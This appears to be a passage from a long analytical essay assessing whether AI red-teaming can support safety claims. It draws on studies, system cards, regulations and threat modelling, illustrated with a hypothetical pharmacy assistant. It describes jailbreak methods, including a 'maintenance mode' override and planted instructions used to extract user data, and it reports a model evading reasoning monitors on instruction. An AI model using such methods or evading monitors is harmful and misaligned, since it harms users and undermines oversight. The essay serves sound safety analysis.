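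The institute's second study, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), covered more of the field and was done with the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. They found that most exercises have the same four steps. The organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, ask them to draw out bad behaviour, and use the results to fix the model and test later ones. These exercises begin after the system is built, and the testers usually examine only its outputs.

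Singh and colleagues want red teams to also examine the organisation that builds a system and the society that uses it. They point to research on how people's routine practices contributed to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A specialist typing into the pharmacy's chat window can't see routines such as the packers' limited check or the pharmacist's lunch break.

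One of their interviewees, an auditor they call David, also pointed out that a red team can't tell how often a harm will occur once people use the product, because red-teamers try as many things as they can while ordinary users just use it normally. Risk depends on that frequency. The chain's specialists might get a wrong dose out of the assistant in 5 attempts out of 100, but the chain could learn very little from this figure about how many of its patients will get one.

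Majumdar and colleagues similarly criticize the field's narrow focus on flaws in individual models, which leaves out what happens when models, users and surroundings interact. But they propose broader red-teaming as the remedy, and Singh and colleagues also want to improve the practice. Neither group argues that hazard analysts should take over the work entirely.

### Critics who do the work themselves

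Some of the harshest criticism comes from people who run red-teaming exercises. Sven Cattell helped organise DEF CON's 2023 event and led the next one, in which nearly 500 people took part and 48 earned a total of $7,850 for their findings. DEF CON's *Hackers' Almanack* (2025) printed his assessment under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Cattell argues that the public can't properly red-team a model because nobody has clearly documented what the model is supposed to do, and that even the largest companies can't afford tests that cover every use.

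The critics agree that something is missing but disagree about what to add. Cattell wants a permanent system through which outsiders report flaws, as they already do for ordinary software. He would start from the uses and restrictions that people want to place on a model rather than from the harms it could cause, whereas an STPA analyst starts from losses. The Almanack's editors are closer to the safety engineers and call for methods of analysis based on a system's intended use and the harm it could do if it goes wrong.

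*When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, by a developer of red-teaming tools at Giskard, describes a common routine in which people run hostile prompts against a model, collect the outputs, produce a nice report and call it red-teaming. The developer admits to having contributed to the problem, because some of Giskard's own tools made this routine easy. The developer compares it to a vulnerability scan and recommends it to everybody as a low-effort first step. The hard part is understanding a particular system and its users, and imagining failures that are on nobody's checklist.

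Others think AI security is an immature field repeating the history of software security. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) compares it with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on penetration testing and a few well-known bugs. Over the following decades, software engineers added code analysis, studies of risk in a system's design and standards for the whole development process. AI security may not follow the same path, because some of the methods that worked on code are hard to apply to language models.

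Most critics have something to gain from their view. Trail of Bits, which published Khlaaf's 2023 paper, sells security assessments. Cattell and the Giskard developer are harder to discount, because they are criticising work they helped make popular.

### Claims that stop short of safety

A defender of red-teaming could reject the first premise because many developers never call their systems safe. The argument doesn't apply to a company that reports only what its testers did and what it fixed.

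Some claims go further than such a report but are narrower than a full claim of safety. Khlaaf and Myers West quote some that AI laboratories have proposed, including that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". They object that the laboratories don't define the key words or say how unlikely the catastrophe must be. The objection is fair for these examples, but a narrow claim can be precise. For example, the chain could claim that a stranger who knows only a patient's name and date of birth can't get the patient's record through the chat window. This claim specifies the use, the hazard and the attacker, and a red team could provide much of the evidence for it.

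Developers can therefore avoid the argument by claiming less, as long as their readers understand how limited those claims are. The misunderstanding that CSET describes suggests that many readers won't understand this.

### Models with no single use

The second premise requires a stated use, and the supplier of a general-purpose model may not have one. An auditor whom Singh and colleagues call Grace said it is hard even to work out what counts as a harm without knowing the use cases. Red-teaming appeals to developers partly because testers can begin without a list of uses.

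Khlaaf answers that each intended use must have its own risk assessment. *Rethink Red Teaming*, an industry paper from Scale AI, similarly recommends that red teams prioritize weaknesses in defined product scenarios, such as a student using an educational app, over abstract harms from a model.

This answer works for the pharmacy, which knows what its assistant is for, but it helps the model's supplier less, because the supplier can't assess every product that its customers might build. The supplier can still analyze hazards that hardly depend on the product, such as the model giving working instructions for a nerve agent to anyone who asks. For other hazards, the lack of a stated use is a reason not to call the model safe in the engineers' sense, and red-teaming doesn't substitute for stating one.

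The requirement for a tolerable level of risk is a bigger problem for the critics. Khlaaf acknowledged in 2023 that such a level is hard to determine while nobody can quantify a model's failures, and Khlaaf and Myers West add that no society has agreed on how much risk from AI it will accept. If a safety claim needs an agreed number, hazard analysts can't support such a claim for most language models either. The pharmacy's analysts could estimate two orders a year for cancelled drugs because a fixed rule in ordinary software controls that hazard, but they have no estimate of how often the model will state a wrong dose.

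The premise is easier to defend if it requires only that someone with the authority to do so state, in words if necessary, what risk they will accept and why. OpenAI's analysts did something like this when they rated Codex's hazards and specified which ratings needed a decision from senior management.

### Red teams that say what they are testing

The third premise is false if it means that no red team ever supplies any of the missing elements. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions, meant to find how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers named the attacker's aims and chose a measure in advance. OWASP, a software security non-profit, tells testers in its guidance *AI security testing* to set minimum coverage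 before they start and to report the kinds of threat they didn't test.

To estimate risk from the price of a jailbreak, an analyst would also need to know how many people would pay it and how much harm the model's help would let them do.

The premise is more accurate as a description of common practice, and some supporters of red-teaming accept much of it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which advocates red-teaming by the public, says that it "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". The paper adds that testers still aim to cover everything harmful a system might do, and that they sort their attacks using detailed lists of risks. Such lists are a step toward hazard analysis, but a general list of AI harms wouldn't include the pharmacy's nightly copy.

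Premise 2 also requires that others be able to examine the method, and on this point the evidence favours the critics. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reliable and reproducible results. The outcome can depend heavily on the testers, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and whether the model can use tools. The same report says that red teams have an advantage over benchmarks because they can adapt their tests to the system being tested. This freedom makes it harder for a second team to repeat the work.

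Testers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats it as an open question whether, and under what conditions, this rate measures a system's safety.

A fair version of the third premise would be that most red teams don't supply a list of hazards that others can check, and that many don't state what the system will be used for. The comparison should leave out the tolerable level of risk, because hazard analysts don't set it either, but leave that decision to managers, regulators or the public.

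### One measure among several

Developers can also reply that they never relied on red-teaming alone. Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming has a central role in corporate messaging and policy discussions, but a company might still combine it with benchmarks, filters and monitoring after release.

The strength of this reply depends on what the other measures contribute. If the pharmacy adds a benchmark of medical questions and a filter for rude language, it has more evidence about the model but still no list of hazards. If it adds the analysis that found the nightly copy, the argument no longer applies. Friedler and colleagues recommend combining red-teaming with impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation, which examine different things.

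Practitioners differ on this point. A security specialist whom Singh and colleagues call Will said that a risk assessment should cover the known problems first, and that red teams are for what nobody has considered. Developers who work in that order aren't substituting red-teaming for hazard analysis. But an industry practitioner called Jasmine told the same researchers in September 2023 that her team used red-teaming to make up for the lack of good evaluation methods, and that "red-teaming is our evaluation to some extent". The team had other evaluations but considered red-teaming one of the most faithful. Her interview shows that some developers have relied heavily on red-teaming, but not how many.

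### Useless, insufficient or harmful

Critics of red-teaming and their opponents often misunderstand each other because they have different conclusions in mind. The most extreme conclusion, that red-teaming is useless, does not follow from the four premises, and the critics mostly reject it. The editors who printed "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit" include red-team attacks in the testing they recommend. A single failure found by red-teaming can refute a claim of safety, and the pharmacy's specialists found 40 problems that patients would otherwise have encountered.

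Once the second and third premises are weakened to meet the objections, the argument establishes a more moderate conclusion, that red-teaming alone can't support a claim that a system is acceptably safe. The argument is most persuasive for a product like the pharmacy's, where the developer could have stated the use and looked for hazards but chose not to. For a general-purpose model, however, the supplier may have no method that would support an overall claim of safety.

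The third possible conclusion is that red-teaming does harm by crowding out better analysis. Khlaaf and Myers West suggest this when they write of developers "substituting" red-teaming for established methods. This conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because an insufficient method can exist alongside a better one. It needs separate evidence about what organisations would have done without red-teaming.

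Khlaaf and Myers West cite Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to work out how to evaluate AI models for military use. They report that it evaluated models' general capabilities instead of building on established safety practice, and that it ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. This shows a government body choosing another approach, but it doesn't show that the availability of red-teaming caused the choice. Jasmine's account suggests that developers may instead turn to red-teaming because they lack better methods. She also said that her team could afford a full exercise only for major releases, so red-teaming does use money that a developer could spend on other analysis.

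The ten specialists' work was a gain for the pharmacy chain if its managers had never intended to do a hazard analysis. But if they had planned one and cancelled it because the red team's report satisfied the board, the report replaced something better.

Researchers could look for this pattern across many companies when a law or a large customer begins to require red-teaming. Suppose 20 of 100 affected developers did hazard analyses before the requirement and 12 did afterwards, while the number among 100 similar developers elsewhere stayed at 20. Crowding out would be a plausible explanation for the drop, especially if internal records showed managers citing red-team results as the reason for stopping. If the number elsewhere also fell to 12, the cause would probably be something else, such as tighter budgets or a rush to release products.

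## How companies and governments rely on red-teaming

The critics' fourth premise is that companies and governments publicly cite red-teaming to support claims of safety. This has become less accurate over time. In 2023 a US executive order made red-teaming central to federal AI policy without settling what the practice involved. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were citing it alongside several other kinds of evidence, and newer laws required more than adversarial tests. Public explanations of how a developer identified its model's hazards are still hard to find.

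### Six exercises, 104 papers and a public consultation

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University searched for reports and news stories about recent red-teaming and studied six exercises. Microsoft tested Bing Chat, OpenAI tested GPT-4, DeepMind tested Gopher, and Anthropic tested two versions of its Claude models. The sixth exercise was DEF CON's 2023 event. For each, the researchers asked what people tested and against which threats, who the testers were, how much time and what access they had, and what happened to the results.

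Testers' resources varied widely. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release, whereas crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Testers with so little time tended to look for harms that were easy to produce. In one exercise, some kept returning to the same kind of harm because the model produced it readily. Half an hour might be enough to make the pharmacy's assistant say something rude, but hardly enough to set up a patient whose prescription changes halfway through a conversation.

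The organisers of the six exercises did not follow a common reporting standard. The public could see examples of harmful behaviour from only three exercises, and a full set of attacks, 38,961 in total, from only one. None of the organisers published complete costs. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

Despite that last finding, the companies did respond to the results by proposing or making various fixes. The sample may also have missed some cancelled releases, because the researchers worked from public reports and a company that shelves a model has little reason to publish one. But Feffer and colleagues point to a problem that a better sample wouldn't remove. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants the release, while outsiders who would recommend blocking it often have no power to stop it.

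Every model in the study had also gone through other evaluations. Developers had scored outputs for abusive language, asked people to rate answers for honesty and harmfulness, and run question-and-answer benchmarks. So even in 2023 these developers were not relying on red-teaming alone. Still, in every case red-teaming found harmful behaviour that the more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

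The researchers then sorted 104 papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks by the approach that each one took:

| Approach | What the researchers did | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | People wrote the prompts and judged the outputs by hand | 20 |
| Brute force with AI | Models helped to write the prompts or find the errors | 42 |
| Algorithmic search | A program kept changing a prompt until the safeguards failed | 14 |
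| Targeted attack | Attackers exploited a particular part of the model, such as its training data or its weakness in less common languages | 28 |

The researchers also sorted the papers by kind of risk. Sixty-nine dealt with risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech or violent images. Only 19 dealt purely with harms that are unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private data, and most of the rest covered both kinds. The researchers think this balance is wrong because it directs effort to outputs that may be harmless in the right setting, though they acknowledge that there is no sharp line between the two kinds.

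Their third source was a public consultation by NIST, which the executive order had told to write guidelines for red-teaming. Even companies with experience of red-teaming wanted clearer guidance. Google complained that the term was "often used as a catch-all". OpenAI and Mozilla, among others, asked NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of the whole system around it. The pharmacy's nightly copy of its records, for example, is part of the system around its language model. Companies and campaigners disagreed about external testers. Google wanted external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", while Mozilla and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wanted independent testers involved.

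### The "security theater" charge

Feffer and colleagues write that gestures towards red-teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk verge on security theater", a display of precautions that reassures people without protecting them much. Their criticism, often quoted without its qualifications, concerns red-teaming as public sources define it. They acknowledge in the same sentence that industry "may effectively apply red-teaming and other strategies behind closed doors".

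The researchers are criticizing how people talk about red-teaming, and they call the tests themselves necessary but perhaps insufficient. They warn that red-teaming can turn into a stamp of approval when a company publishes neither what it found nor what it fixed. Their evidence suits this criticism because public documents show what a company has told its readers and regulators, but those documents are much weaker evidence of how well its engineers work.

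### What OpenAI cited in 2026

AI developers now publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. They also have safety frameworks, policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. The top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is Critical, and the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

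Red-teaming is a prominent part of the case for releasing Astra, but it is used only to show that the model resists jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary for the public, cites internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence that Astra is much more robust to jailbreaks than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers rerun old jailbreaks to check that they no longer work, and OpenAI's attacking models search for new ones. In an announcement about preparing for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor.

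The company also cited a new set of alignment tests and a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It added a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and outside firms tested Astra's hacking skills. OpenAI's summary also includes a result that does little to help its case, which suggests the company was not interested only in appearances. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to.

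Many of the claims are comparisons. OpenAI calls Astra more robust, better aligned and "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than the model before it. Comparisons are easier to test than a claim that a model is safe, but a customer still needs to know whether the older model was safe enough. Suppose the pharmacy's old assistant stated a wrong dose in one answer out of 1,000, and the new one does so in one out of 2,000. The new assistant would still give 25 patients a wrong dose every day if it answered 50,000 questions a day.

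The choice of test can also favor the newer model. One fixed jailbreak test in the card used prompts that attacking models had written specifically to beat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that those earlier models were therefore bound to do worse. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that wasn't used in Astra's training, which reduced the risk that Astra would pass merely because it had learned one attacker's methods.

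Companies sometimes report effort instead of results. In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it had spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. The figure shows that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but readers can't tell from it how many such jailbreaks remain.

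OpenAI did make one absolute judgement. Its leaders, on the recommendation of an internal safety group, determined that the safeguards were sufficient for Astra's public launch. They relied on an internal Safeguards Report, which the card only summarises because the full report could help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the public therefore can't examine the argument for releasing the model.

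In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes how its testing affected the release of a successor to Astra. SecureBio received access on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the outer layer of safeguards switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests from SecureBio's test on evading biosecurity screening. Variants with full safeguards refused throughout, so the flaw was in a backup layer. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and the public release followed on November 17.

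Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether a developer had dealt with the risks its testers found. In this case, an outside organisation, SecureBio, named the flaw and checked the fix. But it had eighteen days from first access to final report, a short time to examine a model this capable, and it looked only at biological misuse.

### What Anthropic cited

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and is available to approved organisations. The November launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), credits the safeguards on cybersecurity and biology with making Fable's general release possible.

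The safety of a general release therefore depends on whether the safeguards work, which red-teamers can help determine. In its June 2026 card for the first Fable, Anthropic reported evaluations of the model's hacking skills and both internal and external red-teaming of its cyber safeguards. When those safeguards detect that someone is using Fable for hacking, an older, less capable model takes over. OpenAI's analysts gave red-teaming a similar role in their 2022 study of Codex.

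Anthropic also held back its first Mythos model in April 2026, giving it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It said it hoped to release similar capabilities to everybody once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. This is a notable change from the 2024 study, in which none of the six exercises had led to a decision against release. But Anthropic said it restricted the model because its capabilities were dangerous, and red-teaming was only one of the ways to learn about those capabilities.

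Some of Anthropic's arguments do not depend on attacks. For the first Fable, Anthropic cited an automated assessment of how often the model deceives people or helps them with misuse. The rate was low and similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published the following month, compares Opus 5 with Fable. Anthropic had judged Fable's alignment risk to be very low, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. Relying on this comparison saves work and is reasonable if the first judgement was right, but an error in the assessment of Fable would carry over to Opus 5.

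Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and complained that the company gathers a lot of data and then judges by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. In one exercise on biological threats, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz asked what score would have triggered stricter safeguards. He agreed with Anthropic's decision in that case and thinks most such decisions are good. His complaint resembles the critics' point about tolerable risk.

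### Whether anyone describes how they find hazards

In 2025, Mylius checked whether the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI described a method of identifying hazards. Some mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts, but none described a systematic method. Mylius contrasts this with the international standard for risk management, which calls for organisations to identify risks systematically, and argues that a safety case can't give much assurance if nobody knows whether it omits a major risk.

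The descriptions have become more detailed since then. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI starts from the steps an attacker must complete and asks which ones are difficult and how much a model would help with them. It wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and used them to test its safeguards. Four more scenarios cover the greater danger of an expert developing a new pathogen. OpenAI also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, which helped it define the difficult steps and added to its list of possible safeguards.

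OpenAI's cybersecurity scenarios are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. Its analysts also consider harm without a malicious user, such as the model breaking into someone's system without being told to. This kind of harm goes beyond the usual picture of an attacker typing prompts and is much closer to the hazards an STPA analyst would list.

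Mylius's finding still holds for OpenAI in a weaker form. The company now explains what its analysts considered and whom they consulted, but in its account of threat modelling it doesn't explain why they chose these scenarios or how they looked for others. A HAZOP also relies on a meeting of experts, but it leaves a record from which an outsider can see which functions they skipped. OpenAI showed its biological scenarios to selected third parties, who may have been able to judge what its analysts had skipped, but the public has no way to do so.

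The frameworks also fix the main categories of danger in advance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the later model was rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical capabilities. Google DeepMind's framework takes a similar approach, in which analysts look for the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a few high-risk domains and then set capability levels for each. Developers also test for other harms, such as encouraging self-harm, but if a pharmacy's AI assistant gave a customer the wrong dose, the error would not affect a rating in any of these categories.

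OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block harmful requests, and monitoring, all of which control hazards that somebody has already identified. OpenAI learned of some hazards from an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then put strict controls on training and evaluation to address the vulnerabilities the incident had revealed. An analyst who drew the test environment as a control structure might have found these weak points earlier, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

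### What the rules require

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times. It defined the practice as "a structured testing effort" to find an AI system's weaknesses, often with the developers' involvement. These weaknesses could include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and the risk of misuse. Companies building the most powerful models had to report the results of their red-team tests to the government.

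Feffer and colleagues objected that this definition left most of the practice open, including which risks to look for, who should take part, what resources they need and whether red-teaming is sufficient. The definition describes red-teaming as "structured" but doesn't specify a method. The order also required federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, but it did not require developers to carry out a hazard analysis. It is the clearest example of a government relying on red-teaming, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

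Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models and conduct and document adversarial testing. They must separately assess and mitigate the systemic risks and their sources, but the Act does not prescribe a method for doing so.

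The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with those duties, is more specific. Companies that sign it must follow a structured process to identify systemic risks, in which they list candidates, analyze their nature and sources, and decide which ones qualify as systemic. They must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They then develop scenarios for each risk, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk that they have set in advance. The code lists red-teaming as one of several possible kinds of evaluation, along with benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

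Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, so they have committed to much of what the critics ask for. A regulator can ask whether they followed the process. Other people will find this harder to check, because the code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and risk reports only where necessary to deal with the risks.

The AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems are the closest to traditional safety engineering. Article 9 requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of a system in its intended use, consider foreseeable misuse, test the system against measures defined beforehand, and judge the residual risk acceptable. The pharmacy's assistant could fall under this article if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. The pharmacy chain would then have to do an analysis much like the one that found the cancelled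 warfarin.

American state laws concentrate on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce the risk and how they use outside assessors. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require red-teaming by name or prescribe a way of identifying risks, so a developer could satisfy it with a careful hazard analysis or with a much looser process that it describes honestly.

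New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, began as a bill that would have required developers to describe their testing procedures in detail. The governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it too now centres on a published framework. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits could make a real difference if auditors examine how a developer looked for risks, but much less if they only confirm that it followed its framework.

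All three states are mainly concerned with disasters. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The pharmacy's nightly copy could send out four wrong orders a day for years without coming close to meeting that definition, because it would harm patients one at a time.

### How far the charge fits today

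When OpenAI and Anthropic justified their releases in 2026, both used red-teaming mainly to test safeguards and also cited other evidence. The charge of security theatre, which was aimed at people who present red-teaming as the answer to every risk, therefore describes their approach poorly. When OpenAI updated the Astra card in September, it warned about its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", which is much the same point critics make about red-teaming.

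A narrower criticism still applies to both companies, which publish far more about their tests than about how they decided what to test for or how much risk they would accept. They may make these decisions well in private, as Feffer and colleagues allowed in 2024, and the European code now gives them a reason to do so. But readers who have only the public documents must largely trust the people who drew up the list of hazards.

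Feffer and colleagues' criticism applies better further down the supply chain. The pharmacy chain's supplier could publish an excellent system card, with outside testers and detailed scenarios about weapons, that didn't address the chain's medication records at all. If the chain's press office then cited the supplier's red-teaming as proof that the assistant is safe for patients, it would be making the kind of claim that Feffer and colleagues objected to.

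## Threat models

A threat model is a statement of who might attack or misuse a system, and with what aims, access and resources. Testers can find failures without one, but they have no agreed way to decide which failures matter or how hard to look for them. The supplier's testers were mostly thinking about people who want help with weapons, but the pharmacy chain has to consider others, such as thieves, bored teenagers and patients' relatives.

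### What a threat model contains

In AI red-teaming, the threat model limits what testers try and determines which outputs count as harmful. In a survey of red-teaming tools, CSET compares AI testers to people a bank hires to break into its own vault. A bank worried about burglars would give them lockpicks and rope, while one worried about people who talk their way in would give them staff files. If the bank prepares its testers for the wrong threat, they may fail to open the vault and leave the bank with a false sense of security.

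A usable threat model needs at least seven entries. The pharmacy's analysts might write this one for hazard H5, that someone other than the patient can read the patient's record:

| Entry | The chain's threat model | What it means for the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A patient's former partner | They play someone who knows the patient, not a professional hacker |
| Aim | To find out which medicines the patient takes | A rude answer or a wrong dose is not a success |
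| Access | An ordinary account in the app, and the patient's name and date of birth | They can't see the model's instructions or the chain's code |
| Resources | One evening, no technical training, jailbreaks copied from a forum | They don't use specialised attack software |
| Attempts | Up to 100 messages, the app's daily limit | They stop each trial after 100 messages |
| Target | The whole assistant, including its link to the medication records | They test the app with realistic records, not the model alone |
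| Harm | The former partner learns of an illness that the patient has kept private (L2) | They check each disclosed medicine against the record, because the model may have made it up |

The chain would need other threat models for other attackers, since a test against an amateur who spends one evening on it reveals little about what a professional could do. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, noted that someone with a more sophisticated method might still get through a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. Repeated failures of one attack can put a statistical limit on how often that attack would succeed, but not on how often an untried method would.

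Testers can also adopt a threat model without noticing, because the designers of red-teaming software build one in. CSET's example is a tool that tries to trick an AI office assistant into emailing company secrets to an attacker. Its results would not fully represent the risk that the same assistant destroys files while an ordinary employee is using it.

### One jailbreak under three threat models

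Suppose a tester finds that when a user tells the assistant it is in "maintenance mode", it drops its restrictions and from then on tries to do whatever the user asks.

The former partner can do serious harm with this jailbreak if the link to the records returns any entry the model requests. The model would then request the patient's list of medicines and print it in the chat.

A customer might use the same jailbreak to ask for the maximum dose of a drug he doesn't take. The assistant should decline, because it is meant to cover only the patient's own medicines. In maintenance mode it gives the correct figure, which anyone can read in a leaflet on the chain's website. The jailbreak saves him a minute of searching, so it is trivial under this threat model.

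A thief who wants opioid tablets gains nothing from jailbreaking the model. The model sends the order, but the ordering system rejects it because the live record has no current prescription. A forged prescription would be more useful to the thief.

The model misbehaves in all three cases, so a tester who counts jailbreaks would record three successes. An engineer with the threat models would address the threat from the former partner first, and might do so without changing the model. If the link returned only the logged-in patient's record, the jailbreak would still work but would no longer expose anyone else's medicines.

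### The security practitioners' critique

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of security red-teaming. Most of them work at Carnegie Mellon University, and some also worked on the 2024 study of six exercises. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about security red teams. All of the AI papers but none of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which a security team and its client agree on the scope and the threats to imitate.

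These counts overstate the difference in practice. A researcher who publishes a new jailbreak usually has no client to agree on a scope with, and a commercial red team may never publish its plans. But the papers show what most newcomers to AI red-teaming will read, and Sinha and colleagues find three faults in the work.

One problem with ad hoc red-teaming is that testers examine the model instead of the system around it. Real attackers use whatever is weakest. A former partner trying to get a patient's record doesn't care whether it comes from a clever prompt or from a password-reset page that asks only for a date of birth, and a team that tests only the model would never open that page. Sinha and colleagues add that secure parts can be insecure in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts with the right controls.

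Testers also ignore easier routes to the same harm. A jailbreak gives an attacker very little if it produces something that a web search would find in seconds. But a model that answers follow-up questions may help a beginner far more than search results would. Testers can determine how much the model helps only by comparing what people achieve with and without it.

The third fault is that testers don't specify the attacker, or invent one without looking at how real attackers behave. Even a careful research paper may describe only part of the threat. *SoK* (2026), a study of how well language models resist jailbreaks, considers attackers who see only the model's replies and others who can inspect its internal workings, but excludes those who can retrain it. It defines the attacker's aim only as making the model break its safety policies and produce harmful content with little effort. This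 is enough for comparing jailbreaks, but a company would also need to know who wants the content and what they could do with it. Sinha and colleagues repeat a related complaint, that jailbreak researchers value small gains in the attack success rate more than real-world effects.

They recommend that red teams write as detailed a threat model as possible and keep to it. The team should base its picture of the attacker on reports of real attacks and the system's logs, and update it as new evidence arrives. The pharmacy's logs might show, for instance, that relatives ask about each other's medicines every day while nobody has ever tried to order opioids. The team and its client should also agree on written rules of engagement that cover the scope, what testers may do and who hears about the findings.

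Some practitioners reply that AI differs too much from ordinary software for this to work, and that the habits of computer security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers don't distinguish between an AI problem and a software problem. Their answer is convincing for the former partner, who could exploit either kind. It is less convincing for harms that involve no attacker, such as when a patient asks a question and gets the wrong dose. Security teams also traditionally deal with harm to the organisation that hires them, and in this case the harm is to the patient.

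### Microsoft's scheme

Microsoft's AI red team does make room for this patient. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe a scheme with five parts: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. The actor may be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Their five case studies show how the scheme works:

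| System | Actor | Technique | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Attacker | Write the forbidden request on top of a picture | Insufficient safety training | Illegal content |
| Language model linked to speech software | Scammer | Jailbreak the model and give it tips on persuasion | Insufficient safety training | A victim loses money or personal data |
| Chatbot | User in distress | Hold long conversations in the role of someone with, say, depressive thoughts | Improper safety training | Harm to the user's mental health |
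| Image generator | Average user | Ask for "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating their gender | Bias in the model | Reinforced stereotypes |
| Video-processing application | Attacker | Upload a specially made video file | Outdated component that lets the file send requests inside the company's network | Access to internal systems |

Two of the five cases have no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider harmful content "probably worse" when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone works to get it. They criticise most AI safety research for assuming that the user is hostile.

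They also advise testers to choose their targets by first asking what harm the system could do, given its abilities and where people use it, and then working back to the ways of causing that harm. The same model is more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story.

The team had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024, and many of them attacked whole systems. In one operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a program calling those functions, and ran the program to extract users' private data. Sinha and colleagues found this kind of work missing from the research papers.

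The scheme has no entry for the attacker's resources or the number of attempts, so a flaw that works every time looks the same as one that works once in a thousand tries. The weakness it lists can also do little more than restate the failure. An engineer who reads "insufficient safety training" learns that the model should have refused, but not what to change. "Outdated component" is much more useful, and in that case the developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

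### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf objects to threat modelling as the main way to study the harm AI systems cause. Threat modelling is a security method, meant to protect the system rather than the people around it. An analyst who begins by asking who might attack the pharmacy's assistant will think of the former partner and the thief, but not of the patient who received the cancelled warfarin, because nobody meant to harm that patient.

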